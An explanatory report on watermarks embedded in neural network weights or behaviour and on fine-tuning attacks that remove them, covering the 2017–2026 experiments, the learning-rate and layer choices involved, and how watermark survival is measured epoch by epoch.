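# Fine-Tuning Attacks on Neural Network Watermarks: How They Are Run and How Survival Is Measured

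## Watermarked networks and the threat of retraining

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the errors. Anyone who copies the finished weights has a network that works as well as the original. A watermark is a secret signal that the owner embeds in a network's weights or behaviour to recognise such copies. Rights holders were already hiding watermarks in images, audio and video when Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed doing the same with deep neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They knew of no earlier attempt.

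Someone who obtains a copy of a watermarked network usually trains it further, on other data or for another task, which changes the weights that carry the watermark. Researchers therefore judge a watermark largely by whether it survives such retraining. In this report, the owner is the party that embedded the watermark, and the attacker is anyone else who retrains a copy, even for innocent purposes.

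### Why owners mark their networks

Good weights are expensive to produce. Uchida and colleagues noted in 2017 that a very deep image classifier took several weeks to train on the latest graphics processors. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Nagai, Uchida and colleagues added the cost of collecting the data, and argued that a company's competitive advantage lies more in its weights than in the design of its network. Two firms can train the same published design and end up with products of very different quality. Nagai and colleagues left open whether copyright law protects weights.

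An owner can lose control of a network in several ways. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, consider a vendor whose customers share or resell a purchased network in breach of the licence. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, describe two real cases. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model, "miqu", to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of an early-access partner. Later that year the team behind the Llama3-V model withdrew it after admitting that they had derived it, without attribution, from another group's openly released MiniCPM model.

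In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying what it had built it on. Within hours, as VentureBeat reported in *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* (2026), a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found a model name pointing to Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released openly. Moonshot confirmed that the use was authorised, but the model's origin had still come out only by accident. "At least rename the model ID," the developer wrote, and doing so would have erased the clue. A signal inside the weights is harder to edit out, because the attacker does not know where to look.

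In all these cases the owner wants to recognise the network itself, whereas much of the public discussion of AI watermarks is about marks in the text, images or sound that a network produces. A text watermark, for example, might slightly shift the choice of words so that a detector with the right key can tell that a passage came from a machine. Xu and colleagues separate the two by purpose, so they count a method as a text watermark if it trains a signal into the weights only so that the generated text will carry it. They also note that many recent authors call a mark for recognising a language model a "fingerprint", a word that used to mean identifying a network by traits it already had, without embedding anything.

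### Bits hidden in the weights

Uchida and colleagues hide a string of bits in one convolutional layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the image. If there are $L$ filters, each $S$ weights wide, $S$ high and $D$ deep, the owner first averages them position by position into a single list $w$ of $M = S \times S \times D$ numbers. Anyone can shuffle the filters without changing what the network computes, as long as they rearrange the next layer to match. The owner uses the average because shuffling doesn't change it.

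The owner then multiplies $w$ by a secret matrix $X$ with one row for each bit, and reads each bit from the sign of the result:

$$b_j = 1 \text{ if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \text{ and } b_j = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the averaged filter has only three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. A secret row of 1, 2 and 0.5 gives 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2, which is positive, so the bit is 1. A row of −1, 0.5 and −0.5 gives −0.45, so the bit is 0. To someone without $X$, the weights look like any others.

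To make the bits come out as intended, the owner adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w).$$

Here $E_0$ is the ordinary error on the network's task, $E_R$ measures how badly the weights spell out the chosen bits, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts against the first. For $E_R$ Uchida and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions. It first squashes each projected sum into a number $y_j$ between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and then adds up the penalties over all $T$ bits:

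$$E_R(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \left( b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j) \right), \quad y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i\Big).$$

Training changes $w$ and leaves $X$ fixed. The penalty continues even after the sum has the right sign. For a bit that should be 1, the penalty is about 0.60 when the sum is 0.2 and less than 0.01 when the sum is 5, so training keeps pushing the sum away from zero, which gives the bit a margin of safety.

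In their main experiment they put 256 bits into a layer with 64 filters of 576 weights each, drew the entries of $X$ at random from a normal distribution and set $\lambda$ to 0.01. The network classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The marked network got 7.97% of the test images wrong and an unmarked one 8.04%, so the watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy. They attribute this to such networks having far more weights than they need. Many settings of the weights do the task about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also encodes the bits.

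Writing the bits into a finished network without regard for its task worked much worse. A weak version left 32% of the bits wrong, and a version strong enough to get every bit right raised the test error to 10.57%. Reading an unwatermarked network with $X$ gave 53% wrong bits, about the rate expected by chance.

### Answers hidden in the behaviour

The owner can check the other main kind of watermark without inspecting the weights. It uses a trigger set, which consists of secret inputs with assigned, usually wrong, labels that the marked network has learned to return. Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images outside the task's classes and assigned each a random label. One swirl of colour, for instance, received the label "automobile". An unmarked network is unlikely to give that image the same label, and even less likely to match the assigned labels on most of the other 99.

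Security researchers call such planted behaviour a backdoor and normally treat it as a flaw. Embedding it requires only extra training examples. Adi and colleagues trained on batches of 100 ordinary images and added two trigger images to each batch. In one epoch, a single pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each ordinary image is used once and each trigger image about ten times. They also tried adding four or eight trigger images per batch, but two worked best. The owner can add the trigger set from the start of training or after the network has finished its ordinary training, and this choice affects whether the watermark survives.

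Both versions returned the assigned label for all 100 trigger images. An unmarked CIFAR-10 network did so for 7, roughly what chance would give with ten classes, and an unmarked CIFAR-100 network, with a hundred classes, did so for only one. Accuracy on ordinary test images was again nearly unchanged, at 93.4% without the watermark, 93.8% with the trigger set included from the start and 93.7% with it added afterwards.

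### Checking for the watermark

The two kinds require different access to a suspect network. White-box verification checks for the watermark using the network's weights, which Uchida and colleagues' method needs to compute the averaged filter. Black-box verification uses only queries and the network's answers, which are enough to check a trigger set. A firm that runs a stolen network behind a website will not hand over its weights on request, but it will classify any picture that a customer uploads, including the owner's 100 abstract ones. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (2026) also lists a "box-free" class for image generators, where the owner looks for the signal in ordinary output images and needs no special queries.

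*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a systematic comparison of watermarks for image classifiers, describes verification in a way that covers both kinds of watermark. The owner uses the secret key (the matrix $X$ or the trigger images) to extract a message from the suspect network, computes the share of it that matches the embedded message, and declares the watermark present if that share reaches a threshold.

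"White-box" and "black-box" describe the owner's access to the suspect network. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker always has the weights, because retraining requires them, but lacks the key. Adi and colleagues require a watermark to survive even when the attacker knows that it exists and which algorithm embedded it.

### Why fine-tuning is the standard threat

Fine-tuning, or retraining, is further training of a trained network, starting from its existing weights. An attacker could also delete small weights, store the weights at lower precision, or train a fresh network to imitate the stolen network's answers, but the early papers all single out fine-tuning. Uchida and colleagues call it the most likely attack and an unintentional one, since people fine-tune to adapt a network to a similar task with little effort, or because they have too few examples to train one of their own. *DeepTracer*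 (2025) still tests its new watermark against fine-tuning, in variants that Adi and colleagues set out seven years earlier.

Fine-tuning is attractive to a thief because the stolen network already works, and a modest amount of further training keeps it working. Lukas and colleagues found that training an unmarked network from scratch on a single graphics processor took one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million images. Attacks that modify the stolen weights, including fine-tuning, ran far faster than attacks that train an imitation.

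Honest retraining can be extensive, though. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long second round of training for Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that updated all of the weights. A Cursor executive cited by VentureBeat said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computation, so Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much as the original training. To recognise such a descendant, an owner would need a watermark that survives more training than the original network received, and the classic experiments on image classifiers did not test that much retraining.

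The attacker wants to remove the watermark while keeping the network's test accuracy, its share of correct answers on examples not used in training. Removing the watermark is trivial if accuracy doesn't matter. As Adi and colleagues point out, setting every weight to zero removes any watermark but also destroys the network. Someone with enough data and computing power can always train a clean network from scratch, but that person has no need to steal one.

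Lukas and colleagues turn the two aims into a rule. An attack succeeds if the watermark score falls below the threshold and test accuracy drops by no more than five percentage points. Their unattacked CIFAR-10 network classified 94.2% of test images correctly, so a successful attack could lower accuracy to 89.2%. The five-point limit is a convention, and it is generous for a product that competes on accuracy. They treat limiting computation as a secondary aim and report running times separately, so an attack that succeeds by their rule can still be too slow to be useful to a thief.

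### The test in outline

Researchers test whether a watermark withstands this threat by acting as both owner and attacker. As the owner, they train a network and embed the watermark, then confirm that the signal is readable and that accuracy has not suffered. As the attacker, who has the weights but not the key, they retrain the network on the ordinary task, with no trigger images in the batches and no $E_R$ term in the loss, so nothing in the training preserves the watermark. They then use the key to measure the watermark score and record it alongside test accuracy, either once at the end or after every epoch. The watermark survives if its score stays at or above the threshold. If the score falls below the threshold while the network remains useful, the attack has removed the watermark.

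Uchida and colleagues ran this fine-tuning test on their 256-bit watermark and could still read every bit correctly afterward. The strength of such evidence depends on how hard the attacker tried. To test against a strong attacker, Adi and colleagues allowed as many training examples and epochs as the owner had used.

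## How the attacker retrains the network

An attacker who fine-tunes a stolen network chooses which weights to update, whether to keep the old output layer, how far each update moves the weights, and when to stop. Depending on these choices, fine-tuning can change the network slightly or come close to retraining it from scratch, so a report that a watermark survived means little without them.

Retraining proceeds in steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples, often 100, and measures the network's average error on them. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error would change if each weight rose a little. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, moves every weight against its gradient:

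$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. If the gradient is 0.5, a weight of 0.2 drops to 0.15 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 0.1995 at a rate of 0.001. Most people who train networks lower the rate during training, on a fixed schedule.

The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also affects the strength of the attack. Adam, a common alternative to SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. The same learning rate can therefore produce a weak attack under SGD and a substantial one under Adam. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) lists the learning rate, the optimiser and weight decay (a steady pull of all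 weights towards zero) among the factors that determine how far retraining shifts a network.

### Which layers change

In an image classifier, the hidden layers turn an image into a list of features, and the output layer turns those features into a score for each class. Adi and colleagues built four retraining procedures from two choices: whether to update only the output layer or the whole network, and whether to start from the existing output layer or a random one.

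| | Keep the existing output layer | Reset the output layer to random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Update the output layer only | FTLL (fine-tune last layer) | RTLL (re-train last layer) |
| Update all layers | FTAL (fine-tune all layers) | RTAL (re-train all layers) |

FTLL is the mildest attack because it changes only the output layer. A trigger image produces the same features before and after the attack, and only the way the output layer maps them to classes can change. RTLL first replaces the output layer's weights with random ones, so the layer has to learn the task again from data that contain no trigger images. Adi and colleagues also see RTLL as a model of someone who wants the network to sort images into different classes. FTAL allows every weight in the network to change. RTAL does too, but it is the harshest attack because it starts with a random output layer, which makes large errors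 at first, and these produce large gradients in the hidden layers as well.

FTLL and RTLL cannot harm a watermark in the weights of a hidden layer, because they don't change those weights. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) put their watermark in a hidden layer, so they test it only with FTAL and RTAL. An attacker who knew which layer carried the watermark could instead retrain little besides that layer. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) describes an attack that updates only the marked layer and the classifier. The watermark remained fully detectable, and the network's accuracy fell substantially. *DeepTracer* also applies all four of the 2018 procedures to transfer between tasks.

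### The 2018 experiment

Adi and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 60 epochs, using SGD and batches of 100. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 20 epochs, so the last 20 epochs ran at 0.001. They reused this last rate for the attack and allowed the attacker as many examples and epochs as in the original training.

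How well the watermark survived depended on when the owner embedded it. Trigger-set accuracy stayed roughly the same under all four procedures on both datasets if the owner had included the trigger set from the start of training. Watermarks added to a finished network survived equally well at best, and in the worst case, RTAL on CIFAR-100, trigger-set accuracy dropped sharply. Test accuracy was almost the same for both kinds of network, so an owner could not have used it to tell which watermark was more fragile.

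In a further experiment that supports this finding, Adi and colleagues played a rival who embeds a second trigger set, of 100 different images, in a network that has carried one from the start. The rival is in the same position as an owner who adds a watermark late. They embedded the new set for as many epochs as the original. After FTAL or RTAL, accuracy fell sharply on the rival's set but improved on the original set.

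They also retrained an ImageNet network on ImageNet itself, updating all layers. The network still returned the assigned label for all 100 trigger images, and its test accuracy stayed at about 66.6%.

### Retraining for a different task

To imitate someone who wants the network for a new task, Adi and colleagues took networks with the trigger set embedded from the start and trained them for another 20 epochs on the labelled part of STL-10, which has 5,000 training images in ten classes. A new task usually needs a new output layer, which cannot return the old labels, so the owner can no longer check the trigger set directly. Adi and colleagues therefore saved the original output layer and put it back for the check. FTLL and RTLL would be pointless here because they alter only the layer that is replaced for the check. The STL-10 results are for RTAL.

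All three networks initially returned the assigned label for 100% of the trigger images. This fell to 72% after the move from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, 62% after the move from CIFAR-100 to STL-10, and 24% after the move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. The remaining matches are far too many to be accidents. An unmarked ImageNet network matched none of the 100 labels, and a random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. In the ImageNet case, the assigned label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 52% of the trigger images.

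To put back the old output layer, though, the owner needs to feed it the features from the attacker's network, and a website that returns only class labels does not reveal those features. The trigger set was meant to allow black-box verification, but after a change of task, checking the trigger set requires access to the inside of the suspect network.

Later transfer tests have had mixed results. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) covers four watermarks for networks that learn image features without labels. The experimenters marked each network on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on STL-10 or ImageNette, another image collection, with 20% of the labelled data. Two watermarks held up well. A third survived moderately, and only in the network's class probabilities. The fourth lost its effect.

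Retraining on different data can also damage weight watermarks. In *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) modified Uchida and colleagues' method to hold more bits. They could still read every bit correctly after retraining their networks on CIFAR-10, even with a different split between training and test data. When they retrained on photographs of German traffic signs instead, the bit error rate rose significantly for both their method and the original.

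### Why a small learning rate makes a weak test

The attacker's learning rate of 0.001 was a hundredth of the owner's initial rate. The owner's training had already included 20 epochs at 0.001, and it ended with low error on the training images and small gradients. An attacker who continues from there with similar images barely changes the weights, because both the gradients and the learning rate are small. The attack then differs from the owner's last epochs mainly in leaving out the trigger images. A watermark that survives it is likely to survive gentle retraining by customers, but the result is weak evidence that it would survive a thief who raises the learning rate.

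Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *REFIT*. They embedded the abstract-image watermark in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks and retrained all layers, as in FTAL, but started at a learning rate of 0.00001 and doubled it every 20 epochs. The change in the watermark was still negligible at around 0.001 and became noticeable at about 0.005. Only larger rates lowered trigger-set accuracy enough to count as removal. The pattern was similar whether the attacker had a fifth of the owner's training images or all of them.

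At the larger learning rates, each doubling first lowered accuracy on both the training and the test images. Both recovered over the next 20 epochs because the batches were full of correctly labeled ordinary images. Trigger-set accuracy kept falling because nothing in the batches could restore it. An attacker can exploit this difference without the key. Chen and colleagues advise starting at a rate high enough to visibly reduce accuracy in the first few steps, but not so high that the result is hardly better than a network trained from scratch.

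Their experiment does not fully isolate the effect of learning rate, because the network reached each rate only after long training at all the lower ones. Two recent comparisons keep the length of retraining fixed. In *Watermarking Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Emerging Networked Applications via Activation Perturbation* (2025), every attack lasted eight epochs. All but one of the older watermarks kept a perfect score at a rate of 0.001, but removal was easier at 0.01. The paper's new watermark stayed at 100% at both rates.

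*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar test on image generators. After 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the owner could read 82% of the bits correctly from one generator's images and 76% from another's. At ten times that rate, the figures were 70% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%.

No single number separates a weak learning rate from a strong one. The 2025 test just described treats 0.001 as small, whereas *ArmSSL* (2026), on watermarks for networks that learn image features without labels, calls the same value high. Ngo and colleagues never went above 0.001, yet retraining on images the owner had not used still lowered trigger-set accuracy for all five watermarking schemes they tested. It is more useful to compare the attack's rate with the rates the owner used in training, under the same optimiser, and to check whether accuracy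 dips when retraining begins.

Ngo and colleagues also found that a watermark lost to fine-tuning at a low learning rate may be recoverable. After attacks at a learning rate of 0.0001, they retrained the networks on the owner's original images, without any trigger images, and trigger-set accuracy rose again for three of the four kinds of trigger image they tried. Recovery was less reliable after attacks at higher learning rates.

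### An attack with a larger learning rate

Chen and colleagues turned their finding into a complete attack, REFIT. They retrained ResNet-18 with SGD and batches of 100, as in the 2018 experiment, but started at a learning rate of about 0.05 and multiplied it by 0.9 every 500 steps. They stopped when accuracy on the training images no longer improved, typically within 20 epochs. They used RTAL when the attacker wanted the network to do a new task. If the attacker wanted the same task as the owner, they used FTAL, because resetting the output layer brought no further benefit.

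They tried the attack on four kinds of trigger set: images stamped with a text pattern, the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, ordinary images with wrong labels, and images with small distortions computed to mislead a classifier. In every reported case the watermark score fell below the threshold, which they set using networks trained without the watermark. When they ran the earlier fine-tuning methods on 80% of the training images, trigger-set accuracy stayed above 95%. Fine-tuning with the larger learning rate removed the same watermarks and made the networks slightly more accurate.

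However, an attacker with that many labelled images gains little by stealing a network instead of training one from scratch, so Chen and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the data. They also let the attacker add unlabelled pictures, like those anyone could download from the internet, and label them with the stolen network. Many of these pictures belong to none of the network's classes, so the labels are often meaningless, but training on them helps the network keep its old behaviour on ordinary images. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, after the attack removed the abstract-image watermark. Before the attack, the marked networks scored 93.63% on CIFAR-10 and 73.37% on CIFAR-100. The unlabelled pictures used for these results come from STL-10.

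| Share of the owner's labelled images | CIFAR-10: trained from scratch | CIFAR-10: larger learning rate | CIFAR-10: with unlabelled pictures | CIFAR-100: trained from scratch | CIFAR-100: larger learning rate | CIFAR-100: with unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.48 | – | – | 65.98 |
| 20% | 87.40 | 91.19 | 92.41 | 56.72 | 68.55 | 71.02 |
| 50% | 91.45 | 92.97 | 93.21 | 68.18 | 72.27 | 72.73 |
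| 80% | 93.01 | 93.93 | 94.00 | 71.71 | 73.61 | 73.70 |

The most plausible thief is the one in the 20% row, who has 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images. That person could train a network that is right 57% of the time, or steal one, remove its watermark and keep 71% accuracy. Without the unlabelled images, the loss of 4.8 points would still be just within the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues use. With no labelled images, the attack still worked but lowered accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. Some watermarks could be removed with less loss. Removing the one made of ordinary images with wrong labels could lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as little as 0.3 points, even without labelled data.

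The attack reduced accuracy more on a harder task. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with 500 classes, the watermarked network had an accuracy of 60.0% before the attack. The larger learning rate alone lowered this to 50.8% with a tenth of the labelled images and to 57.9% with half of them. Chen and colleagues recovered some of this loss by adding unlabelled images and a penalty that discourages changes to the weights most important for the task. With half of the labelled images, the combination reached 59.1%.

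They also repeated the transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, again restoring the original output layer to check the watermark. In the 2018 experiment, 72% of the trigger labels had survived this transfer. With the larger learning rate, the score for the same kind of trigger set fell below the 20% threshold for CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy on STL-10 was 82.8%, almost the same as the 82.9% for a network fine-tuned without any attempt to remove the watermark.

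These results refute the general claim that fine-tuning cannot remove trigger-set watermarks. They do not show how well the attack works with data the owner never used, because the attacker's labelled images in the same-task experiments came from the owner's training set. They also do not cover watermarks read from the weights.

Wang and Kerschbaum tested larger learning rates against a watermark that a small neural network reads from the weights of one hidden layer. Their three test networks recognised handwritten digits, classified faces by gender and rated food reviews from one to five. At starting learning rates from 0.01 to 0.05, the watermark either stayed readable or deteriorated only as the network's accuracy collapsed. By the time more than 15% of the watermark's bits were wrong, the digit network was right about 10% of the time and the face network about 50%, no better than guessing.

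The two experiments are less comparable than their matching rates suggest. Wang and Kerschbaum had trained their networks at 0.0001, so a rate of 0.05 was 500 times the original one, whereas in the REFIT experiments it was half the initial training rate. A network's collapse after such a large increase is weak evidence about milder attacks. But Wang and Kerschbaum also raised the rate gradually, starting at 0.0001 and doubling it every ten epochs. At moderately large rates, accuracy dipped and sometimes recovered, as it had for Chen and colleagues, but the bit error rate did not noticeably change. They found no rate that removed this watermark and left the network useful.

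### How long the attacker trains

Most published attacks run for a fixed number of epochs, and the number varies widely. In *BlackMarks*, Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019) divide the classes into two groups, which stand for 0 and 1, and read a 50-bit string from the network's answers to 50 secret images. They retrained the marked networks on the original training data and could still read every bit correctly after 20, 50 and 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and after 5, 10 and 20 epochs on ImageNet.

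The ImageNet run was shorter because the owner's original training there had taken only 70 epochs, against about 200 for the other two datasets. The attacker's 20 epochs on ImageNet were 29% of the original training, and the 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 were about 50%.

In Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar's attack on a CIFAR-10 network, test accuracy rose only from 92.34% after 20 epochs to 92.40% after 100. Such a small change would be expected if the learning rate was low and the network had already converged. They do not state the attack's learning rate, so the extra 80 epochs may have made the attack only slightly stronger. Li and colleagues likewise extended one of their CIFAR-10 attacks from 20 epochs to 120 and still found no bit errors, though a change of dataset damaged the same kind of watermark.

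An epoch is also an elastic unit, because it grows with the dataset. The number of times that the attacker updates the weights is

$$\text{steps} = \text{epochs} \times \frac{\text{number of training examples}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

Two papers that each report "20 epochs of fine-tuning" can differ tenfold or more in the number of updates, because the number of steps per epoch depends on the dataset and batch size. With batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 but only 50 on the 5,000 labelled images of STL-10, so 20 epochs make 10,000 updates on the first and 1,000 on the second. Batches of 400 would cut both totals to a quarter. For very small datasets, epochs are not a useful measure. In the test on image generators, the attacker had just 50 images, so 2,500 steps meant at least 50 passes over them.

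The effect of retraining depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. Adi and colleagues state that the attacker trained for as many epochs as the owner, which would be 60 on CIFAR-10, or 30,000 steps at a rate of 0.001. (Chen and colleagues, who replicated the experiment, put the attack at 20 epochs.) An attacker with a fifth of CIFAR-10 who follows the REFIT schedule for 20 epochs makes only 2,000 steps, at rates that fall from 0.05 to about 0.036. Adding up the learning rates over all steps gives 30 for the longer attack and 86 for the shorter one. These sums show how an attack with a fifteenth of the updates can push the weights harder, though they don't measure how far the weights move, because gradients differ from step to step and successive moves can cancel out.

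The learning rate and the length of retraining do not together predict how much of a watermark survives. The 2018 transfer to STL-10 erased 28 of the 100 trigger labels in 20 epochs, or about 1,000 steps if the batches again held 100 images. Far longer retraining on CIFAR-10, at the same low learning rate, had left the trigger set almost unchanged. The STL-10 attack used different images and started from a random output layer.

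Some researchers don't fix the number of epochs in advance. In *ArmSSL* the attacker trains until the network has fully converged on the new task, and Chen and colleagues train until training accuracy stops rising. This is closer to what a real attacker would do than training for a fixed number of epochs, because someone who wants a working product trains until it stops improving. It also keeps the test from ending during the early dip in accuracy, when a network with a damaged watermark may still be recovering its full performance.

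## How survival is measured from epoch to epoch

Test accuracy means much the same thing in every retraining test, but watermark metrics differ from paper to paper, and some can still give a perfect score after the watermark has begun to weaken.

### Four ways to score a watermark

Trigger-set accuracy is the share of trigger inputs for which the network returns the assigned label. The bit error rate is the share of watermark bits that the owner misreads from the weights. When retraining destroys the watermark, trigger-set accuracy falls to the level of an unmarked network, and the bit error rate rises to about 50%.

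Both scores count yes-or-no outcomes, so they change only when a label or a bit flips. The embedding loss $E_R$, the penalty that Uchida and colleagues add during the owner's training, changes continuously. The owner can still compute it during retraining, when it no longer influences the weights. For a trigger set, the equivalent measure is the network's average error on the trigger images. Ngo and colleagues plot this error to show how retraining moves a network away from its watermark and sometimes back.

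The fourth score is a p-value, the probability that a network with no connection to the watermark would match at least as many labels or bits by chance. It puts watermarks with different numbers of triggers, classes or bits on a common scale. The probability that the suspect network was not stolen also depends on how likely theft was beforehand, so the p-value alone does not give it.

### The retraining experiment of 2017

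Uchida and colleagues tested their 256-bit watermark in two runs. They first trained on CIFAR-10 in one run and on Caltech-101 in the other, then retrained on CIFAR-10 in both. Caltech-101 is a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories, which they shrank to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

| First training, then retraining | Embedding loss before | Embedding loss after | Wrong bits after | Test error after |
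|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10 | 0.000476 | 0.000866 | 0 of 256 | 7.69% |
| Caltech-101, then CIFAR-10 | 0.00596 | 0.0156 | 0 of 256 | 7.88% |

Retraining did not change the watermark's bit error rate, but the embedding loss rose by a factor of 1.8 in the first run and 2.6 in the second. Even the larger loss was only about a seventieth of the 1.066 measured for an unmarked network.

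These losses must be averages per bit, although the published formula is a sum, because every wrong bit alone adds at least 0.69 to the sum. They can therefore be converted into margins, meaning the distance of a bit's projected sum from zero, where the bit flips. If all 256 sums were equally far from zero, retraining would have reduced that distance from 7.65 to 7.05 in the first run and from 5.12 to 4.15 in the second. The near-doubling of the loss in the first run would then correspond to a drop of about 8% in the margin, and the larger increase in the second to a drop of about 19%.

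The penalty for a confidently correct bit shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the loss roughly doubles each time the margin falls by 0.69. The loss is therefore useful as an early warning, but it exaggerates how close the watermark is to failing. An average can also hide a few weak bits, so it helps to record the smallest margin as well.

The Caltech-101 watermark was weaker from the start. Uchida and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising objects in such small pictures. They also used only 30 training images per category, so each epoch had about a sixteenth as many updates as on CIFAR-10, which may have been too few to push the bits as far from zero.

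It is less clear how strong the retraining was. In a companion experiment on the same network, the first training ended at a learning rate of 0.0008 and the second began at 0.1. If the test above followed the same schedule, the attack was far stronger than retraining at 0.001. The test errors, 7.69% here and 7.66% in a companion run without a watermark, are consistent with that schedule.

The published losses cover only two points, before and after retraining, so they do not show whether the margins had settled by the end or were still shrinking. The perfect scores common in later papers do not show this either. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, for instance, reports a detection rate of 100% after every fine-tuning task at a learning rate of 0.001.

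### Scoring the network after every epoch

An experimenter can avoid these gaps by recording the whole course of the attack:

1. Before starting, fix the threshold, the largest acceptable loss of test accuracy and the rule for when the attack ends.
2. Measure the watermark score and test accuracy of the marked network before any retraining.
3. After each epoch, measure both on the same copy of the weights. At a large learning rate, add a few measurements within the first epoch, when much of the change may happen.
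4. Repeat the test with several random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the examples, and with several keys, meaning fresh trigger sets or fresh matrices $X$.
5. Put unmarked models through the same retraining and score them with the same keys.

The extra measurements add little computation. A trigger set adds 100 images to an epoch that processes up to 50,000, and reading 256 bits takes a single matrix multiplication.

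Results published in October 2026 illustrate why the seeds matter. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) embedded 50 triggers in classifiers that store each class as one long vector, and ran every attack with three seeds. Two of the attacks, both on ten-class tasks, left the same average of 10.7 matches. Two of three runs still reached the 14 matches needed for verification after the first attack, which blended the stored vectors with averages computed from the attacker's own data, but only one did after the second, which continued the ordinary training of a simpler classifier. The average describes none of the first attack's runs, since two had at least 14 matches and the third, given a total of 32, had at most four, fewer than the five expected by chance.

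Testing the unmarked models in step 5 shows whether retraining alone can raise the score. Lukas and colleagues describe a watermark made of slightly distorted images, each labeled with its correct class. An ordinary network misclassifies some of these images, but a network trained to withstand such distortions will classify many of them correctly, and so match the watermark even if it never carried it. An owner who compared the suspect only with ordinary unmarked models would mistake this match for a surviving watermark.

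### What a final snapshot hides

Many papers check the watermark only once, after fine-tuning ends. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025), a paper on weight watermarks, fine-tunes on half of the test images and then checks for the watermark. Other papers track the watermark during fine-tuning. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) plots trigger-set accuracy throughout the attack, and *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) scores its watermark for large image networks after one, three and five epochs.

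Ngo and colleagues recorded uneven accuracy curves. When the triggers were images with added noise, trigger-set accuracy swung up and down on a convolutional network even at a learning rate of 0.0001. The swings were milder on a vision transformer. When they retrained the convolutional networks on the owner's data after attacks at higher rates, accuracy on unrelated trigger images oscillated between low and high values. When accuracy fluctuates like this, the final score depends on the epoch in which the experimenter happened to stop.

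The following made-up example has three watermarks of 100 triggers each and a threshold of 28 matches. Test accuracy stays acceptable throughout.

| Matches out of 100 | Before | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 15 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark A | 100 | 92 | 82 | 79 | 78 | 78 |
| Watermark B | 100 | 45 | 22 | 40 | 66 | 78 |
| Watermark C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 78 |

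All three watermarks would look equally durable if only their final scores were reported. Watermark A's score had leveled off. Watermark B disappeared for a time, so an attacker who stopped after five epochs would have escaped detection. Watermark C looked the strongest for most of the test, but its score was falling fast at the end, and it might not have lasted another five epochs.

Three numbers summarize most of how a watermark's score changes during fine-tuning. The first crossing is the earliest epoch in which the score is below the threshold while test accuracy is still acceptable, and it indicates how much fine-tuning removal takes. The minimum score shows how badly the watermark could do if the attacker happened to stop at the best epoch. The final score is the best guide to an ordinary attack, provided the experimenter stops where an attacker would, because an attacker without the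 key sees only test accuracy and cannot aim for the epoch with the lowest score. Watermark B first crosses the threshold at epoch 5, reaches a minimum of 22 and ends at 78. Watermarks A and C do not cross within 20 epochs but might later, so a plot of the last few epochs is still useful.

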